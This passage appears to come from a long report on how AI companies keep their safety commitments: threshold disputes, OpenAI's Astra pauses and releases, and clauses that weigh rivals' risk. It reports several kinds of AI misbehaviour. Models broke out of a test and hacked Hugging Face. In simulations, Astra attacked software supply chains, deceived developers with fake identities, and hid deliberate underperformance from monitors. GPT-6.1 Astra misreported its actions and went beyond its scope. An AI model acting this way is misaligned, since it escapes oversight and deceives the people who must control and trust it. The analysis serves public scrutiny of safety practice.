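Some disputes are over whether a rule covers a model at all. The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks companies' safety policies, has collected several examples. Gallagher describes them, along with the companies' replies, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The clearest example involves xAI. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher argues that such models may pose a greater danger of loss of control, since they often act on their own. Coding models may merit different treatment, but xAI had written the limit only a week earlier, when Grok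 Code Fast 1 must have been nearly ready. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

Google's case is less certain. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of visual reasoning puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, which the timing supports but does not prove. Even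 on Google's account, a score that more than doubled looks like a material increase, and users had no published evaluation of the improved version.

The disagreement with OpenAI was over the wording of its framework. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattack, its first model to reach that level. Critics said the framework then required safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself, as well as against malicious users. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that requirement. It called the text ambiguous and said it had meant to require safeguards against the model itself only for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text was not ambiguous.

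OpenAI's reading makes the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can measure well, so a model can be exempt from them because evidence is missing. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. By that standard, doubt about the model's independence would have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

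### Staff who disagree

Employees may be the first to notice a questionable decision, and both companies give them ways to object. At Anthropic they can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The recipients of a complaint about the officer must include a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. A change Anthropic published in March 2026 also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic promises to protect people who report problems from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

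Staff need access to the company's information about a risk to object to its decisions. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the information is now too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. But it also relies on employees to speak up if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the complete report. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about the framework or ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details.

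These channels work best when someone has broken a rule. A researcher who believes that a model has crossed a threshold, but accepts that the chief executive followed the procedure, may have no breach to report. If colleagues remain unconvinced, the researcher can accept the decision or leave. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's superalignment team, quit in 2024 and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The reasons for other departures are less clear. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company moved safety work back into its research division, and its ethics lead and chief futurist have also left, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). TNW does not report that any of the three left in protest.

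The same article covers a dispute over whether OpenAI has disbanded its Preparedness team, which did much of the work behind the company's decisions. Under the first version of the framework, the team was responsible for testing models, forecasting risks and reporting to the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

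OpenAI does not dispute that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. It says the research leaders for these areas and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran Preparedness for about five months, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

TNW makes a fair argument for the new arrangement. Warnings can pile up unread in a central team, whereas specialists who sit beside the engineers may get a problem fixed sooner. But those specialists may also find it harder to tell close colleagues that their model is too dangerous to release, and no single team is now clearly responsible for overall risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the day of the denial that OpenAI would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. The new version could specify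 who does the team's old job and whether that person can take a warning to the board without going through the chief executive.

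## What have developers done when they judged their own models dangerous?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or stopped training because of what they had learned about their own systems. The best documented case is OpenAI's handling of Astra, since the company posted about it at almost every stage. Between July and November OpenAI stopped and restarted work several times, and only some of the stops can be explained by its published thresholds.

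### July and August: OpenAI slows down

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform many AI developers use, and four other services. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided task by task what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release.

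OpenAI did not cite a threshold for this pause. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework are based on what a model can do, but here the company was reacting to something its models had already done. Its explanations of the pause also differ slightly. On 18 August it gave both the incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, while on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. Some of Astra's training stopped during that time.

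OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI published the finding on 7 August, the day after reaching it. *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that the company was working to make Astra generally available and needed "a little longer to do this safely", though "hopefully not too long". So before the outside testing it had promised, OpenAI already intended to release Astra and was undecided only about when.

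By 18 August OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, intended for future versions of Astra. Smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said it would first study how its models behaved in the smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were aligned, meaning that they do what people intend. It did not say how much evidence would be enough.

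OpenAI's rule for everyday work was more definite. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. OpenAI announced nothing comparable for the large run.

OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place. It had written those requirements and judged for itself that it met them. Outsiders had helped it understand what went wrong in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that the agents had been chasing a score rather than following a longer-term scheme. But OpenAI did not mention any outside review of the decision to restart.

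### Critical, and safe enough to release

The most direct evidence for OpenAI's Critical ruling on 1 September came from tests in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI's experts supervised but could not offer ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy being tested lacked some of the public version's defences, so they had Astra attack the public version, which it broke through in another 12 hours. Astra also defeated the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

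OpenAI trusted its benchmark scores less. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra easily beat Sol on that too.

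OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. One way for a model to reach Critical is to attack "many" hardened systems, and the two successes OpenAI described were against one browser and one operating system. In tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra succeeded in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but never against a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the higher rating despite this doubt, as the public would want from a company judging itself.

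By then, however, the ruling hardly constrained OpenAI. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it had restarted the large run four days earlier. The halt at Critical ends once adequate safeguards exist on paper, so a developer that waits until then to make the formal ruling will never have to stop because of it. But OpenAI had already been treating Astra as possibly Critical for more than three weeks.

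OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also extended to customers the kind of monitoring it used internally, which can pause or stop a model that seems to be exceeding its instructions.

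This monitoring had become less reliable. It depends partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Astra could control what it wrote there much more than Sol could. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests of ability and hide it, monitors usually missed it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". It went ahead because its other tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. It also promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well. This is another self-set threshold, and OpenAI did not say where it lies.

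### What the outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got less reassuring results. Before the release, it put Astra through simulated cyber exercises that were very hard to solve and in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The institute tested whether Astra would leave the exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack by tampering with open-source software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Eastern Eye. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set, did so in none. In some runs Astra created fake identities to deceive developers.

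None of this touched a real system, and OpenAI's standard safeguards were off. Astra also often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use. But models can be wrong about this. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, found Astra's behaviour concerning because its reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had said were real (quoted in Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

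The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In results that OpenAI published with the model, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the institute ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but it sometimes carried on after receiving only an automated reply.

OpenAI's own test had ranked the models the other way round. It too used extremely hard cyber tasks, and it included a tempting target outside the assignment. Sol attacked that target in about 55% of runs, and Astra never did. The two tests measured much the same fault, so the choice of test could have decided which model was judged worse. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its system card to stress that a lack of failures in one setting does not establish that a model is reliable in others.

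A stronger criticism, made by Rodriguez (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast, is that outside testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI "released it anyway". The published record supports a narrower claim. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days on a nearly finished version of Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning identified the situation as a test. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of Astra's alignment "or misalignment".

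This was one tester's judgement about how much its own short test could show, not a warning against release. Other testers reached firmer conclusions about narrower questions, such as what Astra could do in biology. Rodriguez also cites the finding that Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, but that finding came from OpenAI's own tests. Her underlying worry is reasonable, though. The UK institute also said that limited time had restricted its analysis, and it made no claim about whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving. Neither organisation vouched for Astra's safety, and OpenAI did not wait for longer tests.

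### One model cancelled, the next released

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what it had done. In OpenAI's tests, the model misreported its actions more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It also started tasks without asking and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was better than earlier models at writing and long tasks.

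This time the standard concerned the model's behaviour rather than its capability, and Jain gave no figure for it. OpenAI seems to have relied heavily on a comparison with its current model, GPT-6 Astra. This kind of comparison can stop models from getting worse, but it shows that a new model is good enough only if the current one is. The UK institute published its worrying results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

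OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to use the same base for more reinforcement learning and for later models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Most of the incidents with OpenAI's agents had happened during the company's own testing, so keeping a model from customers leaves much of the danger in place.

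In late September, only about a month after restarting its large run, OpenAI also paused training on its most capable models. InfoCity reports that the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Eastern Eye, it was to last until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards and better alignment. The August requirements may have been too weak, or OpenAI may have found more problems than it expected in its continuing review of past incidents.

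In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both had reached Critical for cyberattack and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public that had reached High for AI self-improvement, a level that does not require a halt. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

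Three months after the possibility of a Critical rating had slowed OpenAI down, the company was selling two Critical models to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI may well have learned how to provide them. In practice, though, a Critical rating now brings a set of safeguards and no longer stops development.

### Anthropic's restrictions and delays

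In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because people might use it to exploit security flaws, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026). Anthropic gave access only to approved organisations. ITPro still described access as restricted in this way at the end of September, so the restriction had lasted much longer than OpenAI's August pauses.

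Anthropic's restraint was also milder, since limiting who could use the model did not require the company to stop developing it or using it internally. That may be why Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's slowdown in August as perhaps the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model over cyber concerns, even though Anthropic had restricted one four months earlier.

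After three incidents that it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. It also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) made the pauses public on 1 September. Some remained on hold until staff had reviewed it by hand or updated the monitoring tools. Much as at OpenAI, incidents prompted the pauses, and work could resume once the company had completed its own checks.

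In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents the company's voluntary measures as a demonstration of principles he wants Congress to make law. He argues that AI is advancing so fast that developers must slow down enough to steer it safely, but he still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

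The waiting period is unusual because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has found a problem. Anthropic does not have to decide whether the evidence is bad enough to justify waiting, which removes one judgement that commercial pressure could distort. Two weeks is still a short time to examine a model, given that METR's investigation of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. The six-week delay will also be hard for outsiders to verify, because its length depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have trained the model.

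### Caution, publicity or a way to stay ahead?

Only two of these decisions kept a finished model from general release: Anthropic's on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra's release, and the remaining pauses affected training or testing.

Some people suspect that such announcements are advertising, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling everyone how powerful it is. An early example came in 2019, when OpenAI withheld one of its first GPT models as too dangerous. Jackson expected the same accusation over GPT-6.1 Astra and did not find it convincing. He writes that many people who build AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety. Some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI lost a flagship product the day before its annual developer conference.

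OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.1 Astra misleads customers about its work is further evidence against the publicity theory. Saying that a model is too good at hacking flatters its developer, but this admission does not, so the GPT-6.1 Astra case is hard to explain as a publicity stunt. Mythos Preview and the August announcement about Astra could have been sincere, promotional or both.

Another suspicion is that restraint protects a company's lead. A developer could keep its best model for itself and a few favoured customers while urging everyone else to slow down. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act on its mission. Nobody outside the company can easily check this, because it depends on what Anthropic would have earned or built otherwise. He also accepts that his strategy of pulling rivals towards safer practices works best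 for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This doesn't show that he is insincere, but it means Anthropic can often serve its mission and its commercial interest with the same decision.

The delays set OpenAI back, but it recovered quickly. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, Semafor reported. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's willingness to lose a few weeks is evidence of sincerity, but only weak evidence that it would accept the kind of potentially years-long pause that Karnofsky feared at Anthropic.

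The companies also decided what would trigger a pause, how long it would last and what would count as a reason to resume. Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's at all, and would rather governments made it. He points out that a company can behave sensibly while its competitors take advantage of the delay.

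In future, delays may also put developers further behind their rivals. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents now do about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. She argues that a company that paused for a month might fall several months behind a rival whose AI could do all of its research.

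## Can a rival's danger justify going ahead?

Developers fear that pausing will put them behind, and some argue that this would be bad for everybody else too. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build dangerous AI whether or not this company does.
2. The total risk is lower if a careful company is among the leaders.
3. A careful company that stops alone hands the lead to careless ones.
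4. So going ahead, or relaxing its own limits to keep up, is safer than stopping.

Anthropic has based much of its strategy on the first two premises. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it calls its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused companies to be at the frontier. The third premise was its main public reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, although it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

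### What would have to be true

The argument that someone else will build powerful AI anyway depends on how soon they would do it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". If "nearly" means a week later, stopping gains almost nothing, but if it means a year later, stopping could be worth a lot. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment.

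Testing the claim requires knowing how far behind the rivals are and whether they would keep going without a leader to follow. Amodei expects authoritarian states to continue even if every company in the democracies stops. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei thinks, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further on its own. Intelligence agencies probably know more about this than any AI company, but currently each company makes its own estimate.

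Those estimates can change quickly. In January Amodei called the idea of "even substantially slowing the technology" fundamentally untenable, although he thought a slight moderation was possible if the United States denied its rivals chips. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi objected that this amounted to a commitment to race. By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

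Showing that a careful leader lowers the total risk is even harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without that company. The company would need evidence that its safeguards are better than its rivals', or that rivals copy them, and that this benefit outweighs the harm from any extra speed it brings to the field. Outsiders can compare published safety policies, as Stelling and colleagues did. But each company decides for itself that it is the careful one, so several rivals could all go ahead, each justifying it by the danger of the others.

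Employees of these companies largely accept that no company can stop alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down unilaterally. They know the industry well, though their jobs and often their shares depend on it.

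AI developers may not be in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure the players are that there is a prize. Under different conditions, both players pause, both race, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up, or both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat.

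The argument for going ahead assumes that a rival who is behind would race to catch up even if everyone else slowed down. If developers are racing only because they fear each other, they need a way to check that everyone has slowed down, and racing makes that harder to arrange. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September plan within 48 hours. Endorsements are easy to give, but these suggest that the American companies may be driven more by fear of each other than by determination to race regardless. There is no comparable evidence for China. Checking would also be difficult, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one serving customers.

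Even if all three premises are true, they mainly support staying at the front of AI development. Relaxing safeguards needs a further argument, because a company that lowers them to keep up becomes less like the careful leader whose presence was supposed to reduce the risk.

### How the exceptions grew

Several companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how the clauses developed. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone intervened. Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governments.

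The October 2024 version was much broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor, nor a catastrophe imminent. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It also replaced its promise to consult governments with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

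The third version, from February 2026, turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic previously started with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if its rivals were lax. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to go further only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic wrote three commitments to fill the gap. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated research:

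| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
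| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The reversal matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, which it concedes will often be the case. The 2024 clause gave it no grounds for lowering its safeguards in that situation, whereas the new commitments do not require it to delay. Anthropic has since added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

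The commitment about being in the lead may already apply. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. If it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow, it would have to delay until it could make the strong argument. Anthropic decides what counts as "clear evidence" and "soon".

OpenAI had no clause about competitors until April 2025. Its clause is stricter than Anthropic's was in 2024. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has already built or released a dangerous system, not just that it is on track to, and can relax its own safeguards only if the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Any adjustment applies only to that type of danger, and OpenAI must announce it and share information to show that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

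However, OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also weighs the risk that other companies' models already pose, based on public information about their safeguards. The clause's conditions do not apply to this step. A careless rival could therefore make an ordinary release look more acceptable, without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards.

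Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took rivals' models into account in some way. Google DeepMind could adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta went further by building the comparison into its critical threshold, which a model reached only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical.

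### Why a rival is a poor yardstick

Marginal risk reasoning is often sensible. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a company that blocks the same help in its own model may annoy honest customers without stopping an attacker. Guarding a model against thieves who can get an equivalent for free also achieves little. But a company has to establish several things about its rivals before it can rely on this reasoning, and Williams and colleagues doubt that it usually can.

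A company that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival is dangerous must first know what the rival's model can do. This is hard enough with its own models, and a competitor's press release may exaggerate. The company must also know that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a tester may not notice others. A company can easily overestimate a rival's model or underestimate the rival's safeguards, and either mistake would help it justify lowering its own.

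Finally, it must show that lowering its safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, this requires that criminals already know about the laxer model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. A terrorist may also use the best-known model even if a laxer one exists.

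The reasoning is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to that advice. The risk of losing control also adds up. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so a company cannot excuse its own model's risk by pointing to its rival's.

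The danger can grow even when firms compare risks accurately. Suppose AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and three firms, A, B and C, are each willing to relax a safeguard if this adds no more than a tenth to the existing risk, which they call a small increase. Firm A goes first and raises the risk to 1.1%. Firm B allows itself a tenth of that and brings the total to 1.21%. Firm C does the same. Firm A then sees that its competitors have relaxed their safeguards too, and starts again.

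| | After A relaxes | After B relaxes | After C relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.10% | 1.21% | 1.33% |
| Round 2 | 1.46% | 1.61% | 1.77% |
| Round 3 | 1.95% | 2.14% | 2.36% |

The risk has more than doubled, although no firm broke its rule. The permitted increase has also grown, from 0.1 percentage points for firm A's first step to 0.21 for firm C's last, because C measured its step against a baseline that all three firms had raised. If the firms had shared a single allowance of a tenth above the original 1%, the total could never have passed 1.1%. But someone would have had to measure the total and divide up the allowance, which no developer can do by itself.

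Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They also describe a faster route, in which one careless company lowers its safeguards and the others follow at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would help here, but it only keeps OpenAI more careful than the least careful company, however dangerous that company becomes.

Comparing a system with others does not have to lower safety standards. European transport regulators use a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones, so a careless operator cannot use the rule to argue for lower standards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

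They also give an example from liability law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that protecting the worker at its own mine would not have prevented the death. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that weakened its safeguards because of a rival might face a similar claim, and would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable because it had once guarded against it.

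### The race to the top

A company might accept all of this and still believe it does more good by staying in the race. Amodei's reason is that a leading company can make its rivals safer. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", competitors adopt a careful company's methods because staff, customers and the press come to expect them.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders can't easily check this, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in. But the mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

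Other companies followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on those frameworks. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI then made the same promise, but thezvi reports that neither company has since given full access, because both want to protect their intellectual property.

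But a company influential enough to spread good practice can spread a loophole just as easily. Anthropic broadened its clause about competitors in October 2024. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose first frameworks had no such clause, added their own within the next six months, though they may have reached the idea independently rather than copied Anthropic.

Amodei's case also depends on the claim that pausing alone would achieve little. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been a waste, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Some people who take the danger very seriously have had similar doubts. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an older forum post, argues that a lasting, well-enforced global pause could reduce risk significantly, but that a pause in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects.

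Critics answer that a pause by one company would also influence others. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a leading developer's decision to give up so much money by pausing would have a huge effect on how the world saw the danger. The author conceded in the comments that Anthropic would probably not pause as the post imagined. Williams and Freund, who support much of the February rewrite, likewise think a pause would have been a credible signal and might have prompted collective action.

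Events in 2026 give this answer some support. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack was one of the two things that changed Amodei's mind about slowing down, and it came shortly before the employees' petition. But that attack was alarming, and a voluntary pause that didn't follow a visible accident might be easier to ignore.

thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic runs two races at once. It encourages rivals to be more careful, but it also encourages them to build superintelligence faster. If its best practices are still woefully inadequate, as thezvi believes, this is a bad exchange. Anthropic could also exert some influence from second place, as Amodei accepts, so the case for leading depends on whether the extra influence is worth the extra speed. Neither of them puts a number on either side.

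Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more concerned with who makes that choice. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race, and Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2026) urges safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies altogether, whereas Amodei's strategy relies on them choosing the most careful one.

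Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would recognise that point. This is a serious gap, because the argument about rivals can justify going ahead at almost any level of danger. The more dangerous AI appears, the worse it seems to leave its development to a careless rival. To limit the argument, a company would have to say in advance what evidence would make it stop even if its rivals continued.

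### Using AI to stop everyone else

Some AI safety researchers have taken the argument further. Setting a good example may not be enough if a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, so they have discussed whether a careful developer should build powerful AI first and use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous version, perhaps by disabling rivals' computers. They call this a "pivotal act".

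Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause hinted at this idea. It referred to a reckless actor who would cause a catastrophe "if not stopped", and to cases where AI would help in the defence. Anthropic did not say what it would do, and its broader 2024 clause dropped the reference.

Planning for a pivotal act could cause the danger it is meant to prevent. Rivals who learned of the plan would have a reason to hurry, and a government might treat it as preparation for an attack, as states do when they fear a preventive war. The developer would also have to trust its AI with an extremely aggressive task when it had the least time to check that the AI was safe. If several companies had such plans, the one that most overestimated the threat would probably act first, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

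Amodei now rejects one part of this thinking, writing that the Race to the Top "does not mean rushing to build safe AI" before others build the unsafe kind. He does want democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and he expects AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. But a company can use AI to patch software or detect an attack without first deciding that a rival is too dangerous to be allowed to continue.

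## When should a developer act against a dangerous user?

Developers also have to judge their own customers. A developer that thinks a user may hurt someone has four main options. Its model can refuse a request, or the company can close the account, warn other companies or tell the police. Each step generally harms an innocent user more than the one before, so the company should want stronger evidence for it.

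A refusal needs the least evidence, because an innocent user loses only one answer. OpenAI closes accounts for breaking its usage policies, and people can break those policies without planning a crime. A warning to other companies could stop a banned user from moving to another chatbot, but it could also shut someone out of several companies' products over a misunderstood conversation. A police report may bring officers to the user's home.

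In June 2025 OpenAI decided that a user had crossed its threshold for a ban but not for a police report, and eight months later she killed eight people.

### Tumbler Ridge

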